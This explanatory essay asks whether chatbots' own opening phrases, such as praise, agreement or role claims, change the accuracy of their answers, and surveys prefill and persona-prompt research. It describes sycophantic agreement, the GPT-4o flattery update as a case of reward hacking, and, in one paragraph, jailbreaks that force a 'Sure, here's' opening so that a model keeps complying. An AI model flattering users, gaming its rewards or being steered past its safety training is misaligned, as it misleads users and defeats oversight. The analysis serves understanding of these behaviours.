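# Does a language model's own framing text change the quality of its answers?

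## The claim, and what counts as a test of it

Framing text sets a tone, a role or an attitude and carries no information about the answer to a question. Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, often begin a reply with framing text such as "Great question!", "You're right" or "As an experienced engineer, I would start with...". Many users find these openings irritating, but some believe they improve the answers. A model's output depends on all the text before it, including the text it has just produced, so a suitable opening might lead to a better answer, and a company that trained its model to drop such openings might make its product worse.

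In September 2025, members of an online forum for programmers discussed a website that counted how often Anthropic's Claude wrote "You're absolutely right!". One commenter argued that writing the phrase leads the model to make a suggestion that "much more closely follows the user's desires", when it might otherwise have stuck to its own earlier approach. A second commenter extended the idea to "Ah, I found the problem!", which the model often writes before it has found anything. Another participant asked how anyone would test this, and warned against deducing facts about chatbots only from the fact that they predict the next word.

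Users in the thread also reported mixed practical experience. One liked to end prompts with an instruction not to comment on the work, and was happy with the results. A colleague thought the instruction hampered the model, because the commentary helped it reason. Another user had noticed that by the time the model started telling them they were right, the session was already getting worse. The original claim is about obedience, and a reply that follows the user's wishes more closely is better only if those wishes are sound.

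### How a model writes a reply

A language model handles text in tokens, which are strings of characters that occur often. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, " tokenization" splits into " token" and "ization", while the short and common " the" is a single token. According to OpenAI's help pages, a token in English is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so "Great question!" is about four tokens. A model may receive "red", "Red" and " red" as different tokens because they differ in capitalization or spacing.

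To write a reply, the model takes in the whole text so far: the operator's instructions, the conversation, the user's latest message and whatever part of the reply already exists. From this it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. An opening therefore becomes input to every later step, like the rest of the text. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) describes the state at each position in the network as drawing on all earlier tokens and carrying signals about the tokens likely to follow. The influence of a model's earlier words on its later ones is called self-conditioning. Its existence is not disputed, but there is disagreement over whether a polite opening of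 four tokens changes anything that matters in the answer.

The way chatbots are trained may explain why they write phrases like "Great question!" Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular conversational style. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI says it first fine-tunes the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In that second step, the model produces replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI reported making five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training.

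A model can learn a habitual opening in training in several ways. The example replies may contain it, or the people or models that score replies may give higher scores to replies that use it. Where the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, an opening may spread because it helps. The habit looks the same in all three cases, so a well-trained model's repeated use of a phrase is no evidence that the phrase improves its work.

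Reasoning models add a complication because they write a reasoning trace, which the user usually does not see, before the visible reply. When the reply opens with "You're right", the model may have already settled the answer in the trace.

### Four kinds of opening

The first line of a reply can contain praise, agreement, a claimed role or a statement about the task. Users tend to complain about these together, but some give the reader more information about the answer than others.

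*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as positive evaluation of a user's attributes, performance or products, and distinguishes it from emotional validation such as "I understand why you feel that way". Praise is sycophantic when it exceeds what the contribution deserves, given what one would expect of that person. For example, warm congratulations for doing a simple sum are appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

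Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) call agreement genuine when the model's answer matches a user's claim that is true, and sycophantic when it matches a claim that is false. They count only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral, so that errors from ignorance aren't counted as sycophancy. In their example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." This reply contains both sycophantic praise and sycophantic agreement, but the praise could occur without the agreement. "You are brilliant" could be followed by either 5 or 6, whereas "You're right" would be consistent only with 5.

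Agreement with a claim is more than framing because it commits the model to a proposition, so its effect on correctness should depend on whether that proposition is true. An experiment that averaged over users who were right and users who were wrong might find no effect of "You're right", even if the phrase improved answers in one group and worsened them in the other.

A claimed role ("As a tax lawyer...") describes the supposed writer. It may make the reply's vocabulary and style more like that person's, but it does not directly favour one answer over another. Statements about the task can partly constrain the answer. "I found the problem" commits the reply to naming some problem without settling which, and "Actually, that's not right" commits it to a change of course.

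The effect of an opening can depend heavily on whether it supplies content or only sets a tone. In an experiment on factual recall, *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplied the beginning of a model's answer to open-ended questions and let the model finish. The opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by +0.8, +0.7 and −0.7 percentage points in three comparisons. Supplying the first token of the correct answer instead raised accuracy by 13.0, 20.8 and 12.7 points. In a related control, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy to 7 to 15 points below the level without any help. Pooling these results under "starting the model's answer for it" would wrongly suggest that the opening with no content also had a large effect.

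### Three questions under one name

People who argue about whether framing matters may have any of three things in mind: words in the user's message, words that an experimenter puts into the reply, or words that the model produces by itself. A little notation keeps them apart. Let *x* be the prompt, *c* the opening of the reply and *y* everything after the opening. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, factor the probability of a whole reply as

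$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to open in that way, and the second is how it continues once it has.

Framing by the user changes *x*. It includes persona prompts, which give the model a role ("You are an expert physicist"), and emotional prompts ("This is very important to my career"). Experiments on these prompts are easy to run, so the literature on them is large. They provide only indirect evidence about openings, because post-training teaches a model to treat the user's words as a request to satisfy, and the same words may not have the same effect in the model's own reply.

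The experimenter can fix *c* by writing the first words of the reply, called a supplied opening or prefill, and letting the model continue with its weights unchanged. This isolates the second factor, *p(y | x, c)*.

A spontaneous opening is one that the model produces unprompted, and it is the kind that users complain about. How much such openings matter in ordinary use depends on how often the model writes the phrase, on which prompts, and how the phrase changes the continuation there. An opening can have a large effect when supplied but almost never occur spontaneously. Wang and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B, a base model, on 500 competition mathematics problems. In 2,000 ordinary replies, the model never began directly with the word "Okay", to which it gave a probability of about one in 77,000, so that opening had no effect on those replies. When the researchers forced the reply to begin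 with "Okay", accuracy rose from about 42% to 75%.

If the prompt and the opening tokens are the same, the continuation has the same probabilities whether the model or an experimenter wrote the opening, because the model computes them from the text alone. Any reasoning trace before the visible reply must also be the same. Prefill experiments can therefore provide evidence about a model's own habits. But the equivalence holds only prompt by prompt, and an experimenter who pastes "Great question!" in front of every answer will include many prompts on which the model would never have written it.

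Telling a chatbot to stop flattering is another intervention. It removes some spontaneous openings by adding an instruction to *x*, and that instruction can itself affect the answer.

### Correct answers and answers that people like

Two measures of success are common in these experiments. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, when the correct answers are known. Judged quality is a rating by people or by another model, and it may reflect style as well as correctness.

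Praise could change an answer's rating without changing its accuracy. Vennemeyer and colleagues, reviewing earlier research in their 2026 paper, report that praise from computers affects people's mood, trust and evaluations even when they recognise it as insincere. If a judge gives a reply a higher mark because it opens with "What a sharp observation", the opening has improved judged quality, even though the rest of the reply may be word for word the same. An experimenter can guard against this by deleting the opening before the judge reads the reply.

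The distinction has had practical consequences. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o markedly more flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode treats it as a case of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without delivering what the score is supposed to measure, and calls the result "superficial approval". Many requests, such as those for advice or an essay, have no answer key, so judged quality is the only measure available. But a finding that people prefer replies with warm openings would not support the claim that the openings make a model reason better.

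### Why counting praised replies is not enough

The obvious test of the claim, which is to sort a large number of replies by whether they open with praise and see which group contains more correct answers, can give the wrong result. A small made-up example shows how.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. It answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. It also praises the user on 60% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, perhaps because the easy ones come from cheerful beginners. Within each group, praise makes no difference to the answer.

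| | Praised replies | Of these, right | Unpraised replies | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 300 | 270 | 200 | 180 |
| Hard questions | 100 | 50 | 400 | 200 |
| All questions | 400 | 320 (80%) | 600 | 380 (63%) |

Praised answers are right 80% of the time and unpraised ones 63%. The 17-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions, because three-quarters of the praised replies answer easy questions and only a third of the unpraised ones do. If the experimenter had written praise at the top of all 1,000 replies, 700 would have been right, the same number as with no praise on any of them.

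Models distribute praise unevenly enough to make this bias a real risk. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' 2026 study, human annotators found excessive praise in about half of GPT-5.4's replies on moral reasoning and in 1% of those on chemistry. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, which is probably what the forum user saw when sessions got worse after "You're right". A model tends to write that phrase after a user has corrected it, and users correct models when the work is going badly.

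Comparing replies to the same question controls for difficulty. Wang and colleagues did this with another pattern in the replies from Olmo-3-7B. A full stop and a blank line opened 50% of its correct answers and 14% of its incorrect ones. On the 340 problems where some replies began that way and others did not, those that did were right 47 percentage points more often. They still call this comparison observational, so they forced the opening on every problem, which raised accuracy from 42% to 77%. The correlation had correctly suggested that the opening helps, but this was in a base model, and the opening usually led straight into a worked solution. A variant of the same opening added only 1.6 percentage points in a post-trained version of the model, which was already right 92% of the time.

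The blank line and the imaginary praise each first appeared as a striking difference between two groups of replies, and only an intervention could show which effect was real. With a base model and a single fixed prompt, an intervention might not be necessary, because chance alone determines which opening the model produces. With chatbots in use, the conversations already differ before the opening appears, and where there is a reasoning trace, good reasoning could produce both a confident first sentence and a correct answer. To find out what the opening contributes, the experimenter has to set it, leave everything before it unchanged, and compare the answers with those that follow a different opening or none.

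## How earlier words could change a later answer

An opening can affect an answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow it. There are three main accounts of how a few polite words might do this. The model may continue the text as its likely author would, so that words typical of a competent author make a competent answer more likely. The extra tokens may give the network more computation, whatever they mean. Or the opening may state a position, which makes answers that agree with it more likely. All three could operate in the same reply, but they differ on which openings should matter and by how much.

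### Inference about the author

Pretraining text comes from many writers, some of whom know far more than others. A model will predict the rest of a half-finished physics answer better if its predictions depend on whether the answer so far reads like a physicist's or a confused student's. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains the general reason. A speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. "Infer" here means only that the network's internal state carries information about the writer and that this information affects the next prediction.

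*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the effect with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its writers believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where the two sets contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling who wrote them. A simple classifier could identify the type of writer from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of writer, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

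Andreas sees the same process in larger models' results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories cut it to below 20%. But the professor's prompt also contained examples of truthful answers, so the attribution alone may not explain the improvement.

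Those models had little in common with current chatbots, which have had far more post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to current chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, whose responses the model then writes. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some support for this account, reporting that assistants fine-tuned on third-person stories about people picked up traits from the characters they resembled. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour their account explains.

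### What a sign of competence is worth

Suppose a text has one of two possible authors: a good one, who answers 80% of questions correctly, and a poor one, who answers 30% correctly. If the framing *c* matters only through what it reveals about the author *a*, the chance of a correct answer to question *x* is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x, c) = \sum_a P(a \mid x, c)\; P(\text{correct} \mid x, a).$$

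*R²A* (2026), a paper on giving models personas, uses a formula of the same form. It points out that the formula describes behaviour and does not require the network to have separate parts for selecting a character and acting it out.

If the two authors are equally likely at the start, expected accuracy is halfway between 30% and 80%, or 55%. If the text then includes a phrase that good authors write three times as often as poor ones, the odds on a good author go from 1:1 to 3:1 by Bayes' rule. That is a probability of 75%, which raises expected accuracy to 67.5%.

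Post-training might leave much less doubt about the author. If the model starts with a probability of 0.97 on the good author, its accuracy is already 78.5%. The same phrase raises that only to 79.5%, and complete certainty would raise it to 80%. But a phrase 30 times more likely to come from a poor author brings the odds back to nearly even and cuts accuracy to about 56%.

| Framing | Accuracy if a good author has prior probability 0.5 | Accuracy if it is 0.97 |
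|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 78.5% |
| Three times likelier from a good author | 67.5% | 79.5% |
| Three times likelier from a poor author | 42.5% | 75.8% |
| Thirty times likelier from a poor author | 31.6% | 55.9% |

These percentages are invented, but other numbers would show the same asymmetry. If a model already writes as a competent assistant, another sign of competence can improve its answers only a little, while a strong sign of incompetence can make them much worse. It is also doubtful that praise is a sign of competence at all. For that to be true, "Great question!" would have to appear more often before good answers than before bad ones in the training text, and people also say it to stall.

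Some research suggests that the starting expectation in real chatbots is strong. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes a default Assistant character that stands out in a post-trained model's internal representations and behaviour. Marks and colleagues report that certain conversations, such as emotional ones, can still make models drift away from this character, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines how reliably models stay in it.

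### Bad code after bad code

The best-known evidence for author inference comes from programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code. The researchers gave it 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In one condition the examples were correct, and in the other they contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that stopped one step too early. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

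The gap also grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models wrote more correct code overall, and attributes the widening gap to imitation, since buggy code in the training data probably tends to precede more buggy code and a better predictor reproduces more of the bugs. The Codex researchers thought it unlikely that strange input had simply confused the model, because public code is full of such mistakes.

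Neither explanation settles whether the model reproduces the general standard of a careless programmer or copies particular faulty patterns. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) found that GPT-4 completed bug-prone code correctly 12.27% of the time, against 29.85% for ordinary code. Bug-prone code may just be harder to write, so this comparison is weak evidence that the model imitates a careless programmer. Of the bugs the study's seven models produced, 44% were identical to bugs in the projects' history, which looks more like copying or memory than imitation of a general standard.

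Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two possibilities by testing current coding agents in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, an agent wrote the same missing function twice, once where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and once where it was insecure. Insecure code lowered the share of secure solutions by 35.4 percentage points on average across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%. In a separate set of 96 tasks, the agents wrote a new web application next to finished applications that it did not depend on. Insecure finished applications lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

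The researchers then limited the flaws in the neighbouring applications to kinds that did not apply to the new one. If the agents had been writing as a careless author would, their work should still have got worse. It changed little and in no consistent direction, so the agents seem mainly to have copied patterns that fitted the task. When asked to review their vulnerable code, they also identified the flaw in about 70% of cases.

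This weakens the Codex result as evidence about openings. "Great question!" contains no faulty loop for the model to copy, so it could affect the answer only if the model drew a more general inference about the author, and the programming evidence for that kind of inference is weak.

### Chess players of different strengths

Chess gives a cleaner test, because players have numerical ratings and a computer can check their moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied models that learned chess by predicting the text of games. The models' internal activity contained an estimate of the players' skill, and adding a vector to that activity could raise or lower the estimate. In games from the normal starting position, raising it improved play slightly, while lowering it worsened play significantly. In games that began with 20 random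 moves, raising it increased the win rate against a weak chess program by up to 2.6 times.

The pattern is similar to the one in the table. A sensible reading is that random moves look like the work of terrible players, so the models played terribly until the intervention corrected that impression. With a normal opening, the intervention had less of a bad impression to correct.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that chess knowledge was still present inside a network when it played badly to imitate a weaker player. The researchers used Maia-2, which takes a player's rating as an input and predicts the move such a player would make. They chose positions in which it blundered at low ratings and found the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity with about 96%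 accuracy, and this hardly varied with the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%.

That is a large effect of the supposed player's skill on the quality of the moves, but the positions were selected to show one. Maia-2 is also given the player's rating directly and was trained on weak players' mistakes. A chatbot has to infer any similar information from the text, and post-training has pushed it to give everyone good answers.

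### When the model writes the evidence itself

Author inference has an odd consequence when the model writes the opening itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

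The model now has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It picks at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. If it picks box 1, it applies the rule it learned and predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the true chance is one half. If θ is the location of the prize and *a* is the chosen box, the model has used P(θ = *a* | *a*) = 1, which is right for an expert's choice. It should have used P(θ = *a* | do(*a*)) = 1/2, where "do" marks a choice made without information about θ. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion.

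"I found the problem!" works in much the same way. A programmer usually writes it after finding the problem, so in human text a correct diagnosis usually follows. If a model writes it before finding anything, the next sentence will probably present a diagnosis with confidence, but the phrase doesn't make that diagnosis correct.

The mistake disappears when the context already reveals the hidden fact, because the choice then adds no information. Similarly, if the conversation and the post-training already point to one Assistant as the author, four tokens of praise should add very little information about who is writing.

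### Extra computation

The network applies a fixed number of layers to each token. At every layer, a position can draw on what the network has computed for earlier positions, so a longer text gives the network more places to compute something about the question. An opening could therefore help even if it were meaningless. If this were the only way openings helped, "Great question!" would help exactly as much as any other four tokens, including filler such as a row of dots. This is easy to test, and several experiments have used such filler.

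Meaningless tokens also add less than written reasoning. When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes input to the first layer at the next position, so the calculation can continue through all the layers again. "Great question!" is the same text whatever the problem is, so it cannot carry a result forward. It adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. In a reply with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, it would account for only 0.2% of the text.

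An experiment in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard these effects can be to tell apart. Four DeepSeek models attempted pairs of mathematically unrelated problems. They solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt contained nothing about the first, and 57.2% of the time when it contained the first problem's answer. The number of extra tokens is not a good explanation for this gain, because adding the full reasoning for the first problem, which is much longer, raised the rate only to 58.3%. The gain might instead come from the impression of a competent solver, but the prompts also differed in their instructions, which could account for all of it.

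### Commitment to a position

In any kind of text, a reply that begins "You're right" rarely goes on to contradict the user. Once the model has written the phrase, it is therefore more likely to give an answer that agrees with the user, regardless of who the author is or how many tokens the phrase takes up. This effect, commitment, improves accuracy only if the user is right. Under commitment, praise alone should have no effect.

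Attacks on chatbots' safety training exploit this tendency. Some use odd strings of characters, which the attacker finds by searching for ones that make the model begin its reply with words like "Sure, here's instructions". Once the model has begun to comply, it usually continues. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model inferring from the start of the reply that the Assistant is the sort of character that is complying on this occasion, so the commitment and author-inference explanations overlap here. They predict different results on unrelated questions. If "You're right" makes the model write as a generally agreeable or careless author, its later answers on other subjects should suffer too, whereas commitment to one claim should affect only answers that bear on that claim.

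A model does not always stick to its first answer. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 began its visible reply by saying no, then wrote that the sum was correct and apologised for the confusion. Experiments on error feedback can measure how often models correct their own early mistakes and how often they build on them.

### What deleting an opening would do

To find the effect of removing an opening, add up the earlier formula for a whole reply over all the ways the reply might begin:

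$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{openings}} P(\text{opening} \mid \text{question}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{opening}).$$

Here "no opening", where the model goes straight to the substance, counts as one of the possibilities. For a given question, let *q* be the probability that the model starts with praise, *A*ₚ its accuracy after praise and *A*ₒ its accuracy after anything else. Its overall accuracy is *qA*ₚ + (1 − *q*)*A*ₒ. If the software now blocks praise, and the model chooses among the other openings in the same proportions as before, accuracy becomes *A*ₒ. The change is

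$$A_o - \big[\,qA_p + (1-q)A_o\,\big] = q\,(A_o - A_p).$$

Blocking praise can therefore cause a large loss only if the model often writes praise and the praise helps its answers. One base model almost never began with "Okay" on its own, so blocking the word would have lowered its score by only around 0.0004 percentage points, even though the word helped a lot when researchers supplied it.

The two-author example gives a more typical figure. Suppose good authors open with a certain phrase 30% of the time, poor ones do so 10% of the time, and the prior probability of a good author is 0.97. The model then writes the phrase in about 29% of replies. It is right 79.5% of the time after the phrase and 78.1% of the time without it, for the original average of 78.5%. Blocking the phrase lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, only because its absence is slight evidence of a poor author. If the company instead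 trains the Assistant never to write the phrase, its absence no longer suggests a poor author, and even that small loss should disappear.

Other ways of removing the praise have different effects. A filter that hides the praise from the user after the model has generated it leaves the rest of the reply unchanged, so accuracy cannot change, though judged quality might. Replacing the praise with one fixed phrase changes accuracy by *q* times the difference between accuracy after that phrase and accuracy after the praise. Retraining can change the probabilities of the openings and of everything after them, so its effect has to be measured.

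### Why position matters

All of this assumes that the opening comes before the work. In a model that answers directly, or that reasons in its visible reply, it does. A reasoning model writes its trace *r* first, then the opening *c*, then the rest of the reply *y*:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{r,\,c} P(r \mid x)\; P(c \mid x, r)\; P(y \mid x, r, c).$$

If the trace already contains a worked solution, the last factor will hardly depend on *c*. The praise then comes after most of the work, so it can have little influence, whichever account is right. Claude Haiku 4.5's reply about 3 + 5 fits this. The trace had reached the correct answer, and the final answer was correct even though the visible reply opened with a contradictory "No". This also shows that a trace does not fully control the first visible words. Marks and colleagues attribute the "No" to a strong bias towards that reply when the user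 asks a yes-or-no question about simple arithmetic.

In a long session, an opening phrase could affect later replies even if it could not affect the reply it opens. A coding agent may write "You're absolutely right!" and then spend an hour editing files, and the phrase stays in the context of later replies if the software keeps the conversation history. However, the model may produce a new reasoning trace at each step, and the files and test results it reads will usually contain far more information than the phrase.

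### The trouble with arguing from prediction

The programmers' forum participant who asked how anyone would test the claim had a good reason to distrust arguments of this kind. The participant recalled that a couple of years earlier, most people would have said that being next-token predictors would prevent language models from ever becoming effective coding agents. Language models are next-token predictors, but they became effective coding agents anyway.

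Author inference is open to the same complaint. It can explain a benefit from praise if praise is typical of patient experts, and harm if praise is typical of people with nothing to say. Without a measured likelihood ratio, it cannot rule out either result. Post-training makes the explanation harder to apply because it rewards whole replies, so a chatbot no longer purely predicts text that people wrote. Marks and colleagues themselves think it somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only an update on who the author is. The forum post *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* goes further and objects to the idea that a model chooses from a fixed set of personalities. It argues that people also infer who they are from their past behaviour but can reflect on it, and that AI systems will increasingly be able to do the same.

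These accounts still help in deciding what to compare. Comparing praise with a neutral phrase of the same length would separate the effect of its meaning from the effect of extra computation. Testing "You're right" separately on true and false claims would show whether writing the phrase commits the model to agreeing even when the claim is false. The simplest test of author inference is to tell a model that it is an expert and count its correct answers.

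## Experiments that tell the model it is an expert

Prompt-writing guides often suggest giving the model a role, such as "You are an expert physicist". If a model adjusts its answers to signs of who is writing them, an expert role should raise its accuracy. Researchers have tested this since 2023 and reported both large gains and large losses. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments used different definitions of a good answer.

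### A method that judges liked

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write the expert descriptions automatically. They gave it three sample descriptions and had it write a new one for each of 52,000 instructions. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it described a physicist who specialized in atomic structure and knew the forces that act inside atoms. The researchers put each description in front of its instruction and collected GPT-3.5's answers. They then had GPT-4 compare 500 of these answers with ordinary ones, shown in random order. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary one 23%.

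The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108. Xu and colleagues took this as a possible sign of thoroughness, but models used as judges tend to favour long answers, so length may explain some of the preference.

GPT-3.5 sometimes began its answer with a phrase like "As a physicist specializing in atomic structure, I can...". Xu and colleagues did not want these phrases and deleted them before GPT-4 compared the answers, so the phrases could not have directly affected GPT-4's judgments. But GPT-3.5 had written the rest of the answer after the phrase, which could still have influenced it. The experiment cannot show whether it did, because they did not compare answers that began this way with answers that did not.

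GPT-4 also judged the answers without an answer key. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested the technique in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). They used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and 750 reasoning questions they had checked by hand. Accuracy rose by 1% on average. If the technique had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five (p = 0.21). The original result could still be right about which answers GPT-4 prefers.

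### 162 roles on factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early test of accuracy in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They used 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother, friend or boss. They tested each role with nine open-weight models from four families, on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers school, university and professional subjects. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the person it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer").

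None of the 162 roles significantly improved answers compared with giving the model no role. Most made no detectable difference, and a few made answers worse, as "ecologist" did for a Mistral model. Two Qwen2.5 models, one about ten times the size of the other, showed no significant change with any role.

Matching the role to the subject helped very little. The lawyer role did better than the doctor role on law questions, but matching roles beat mismatched ones by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. Prompts that described the listener also did slightly better than prompts that described the model. This is some evidence against the idea that a role works by presenting the author as competent, although the comparison averages over all the roles, including those unrelated to competence.

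Zheng and colleagues then asked whether each question might have its own best role. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raised accuracy a great deal, but picking in hindsight would raise accuracy even if roles were useless. If changing the role only made a model guess again at random among four options, the chance that at least one of ten roles gave the right answer would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, and with 162 roles it would be almost certain. A better test is to pick the role in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried choosing the role most similar to the question, and trained classifiers to predict the subject or the best role. Most of these methods barely beat choosing a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

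Giving a model a role affects its answers more than rewording the prompt does, but does not reliably improve them. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Answers varied more across the personas than across the rewordings for every model and dataset.

### Experts, names and favourite colours

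Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, began by asking what a role ought to do. Let *M*(*p*, *T*) be a model's accuracy on task *T* with persona *p*, and let ∅ stand for no persona. The advantage of a persona is

$$\mathrm{Adv}(p, T) = M(p, T) - M(\varnothing, T).$$

They set three criteria:

- **Expertise advantage.** An expert in the subject of the task should do at least as well as no persona, so Adv should not be negative.
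- **Robustness.** Details that have nothing to do with the task should not matter. The score is the lowest Adv among a group of irrelevant personas, and it should be zero.
- **Fidelity.** More education or closer expertise should go with better results. The score is Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between the expected ranking of the personas and the observed one, which runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

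They tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions. The tasks covered factual knowledge, logic puzzles and mathematics, and all had known answers. Some expert roles were fixed for a whole task ("an expert in biology"). For others, a model read each question and named an expert at one of three levels of specificity, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilization.

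Expert roles improved performance or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, with no significant losses from the question-by-question experts and a significant gain on 37% of tasks from experts at the middle level of detail. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks when given the narrowest kind of expert role, twice as many as it improved on. Expert roles tended to help or make no difference in history, but to hurt or make no difference in physics and engineering.

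The irrelevant details had a surprisingly large effect. The researchers gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and accuracy on some tasks fell by almost 30 percentage points. Depending on the model, the details significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse. The robustness score somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the worst of twelve noisy results will tend to fall below the baseline even if names have no effect. But a regression that used all the irrelevant personas, rather than only the worst, also found significant losses. Larger models were no more robust.

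A favourite colour is unrelated to competence, so author inference does not explain these losses. Some of the losses might come from the format of the replies, because the scoring software looked for expected patterns and could have missed correct answers in other forms. If adding a few words to a prompt changes accuracy by several points, experimenters cannot assume that the meaning of those words caused the change.

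The results on fidelity were in the expected direction but small. Each step up in education, from uneducated through primary school to graduate, added 0.7 percentage points on average, and each step towards a narrower specialism added 0.8. At that rate, all five steps of education would add about 3.5 points.

### Better ratings and worse exam results

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They suggested that a persona helps with skills learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but interferes with knowledge learned in pretraining. They tested this on six models with 12 personas, each written at three lengths (about 150, 75 and 5 tokens). The shortest mathematician prompt was "You are a mathematician." The longest described someone who double-checked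 every operation and watched for sign errors.

The study measured judged quality with MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised the ratings in five categories, including information extraction (+0.65), science and engineering (+0.60) and reasoning (+0.40), but lowered them in coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10). In one example, a model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but with the mathematician persona its reply gave nine as the number of outcomes that total less than 3, when there is only one.

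Every length of persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. The loss varied greatly between models, as did the effect on ratings. The last two models in this table learned to reason step by step from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matched persona | MT-Bench, no persona | MT-Bench, matched persona |
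|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

Llama, which has had more training to follow an operator's system prompt, was also more sensitive to whether the persona appeared there or in the user's message. The placement made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral.

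The division between style and knowledge looks less secure in the detailed results. With Mistral, the persona lowered the ratings in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where it should have helped most. Each category has only ten questions, so the ratings are imprecise. Qwen's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, but the margins of error were 0.58 and 1.0, and another model rated the code without running it. The paper's figures also do not fully agree, since the gain in extraction is 0.65 in the main discussion and 0.20 in the full results for Qwen.

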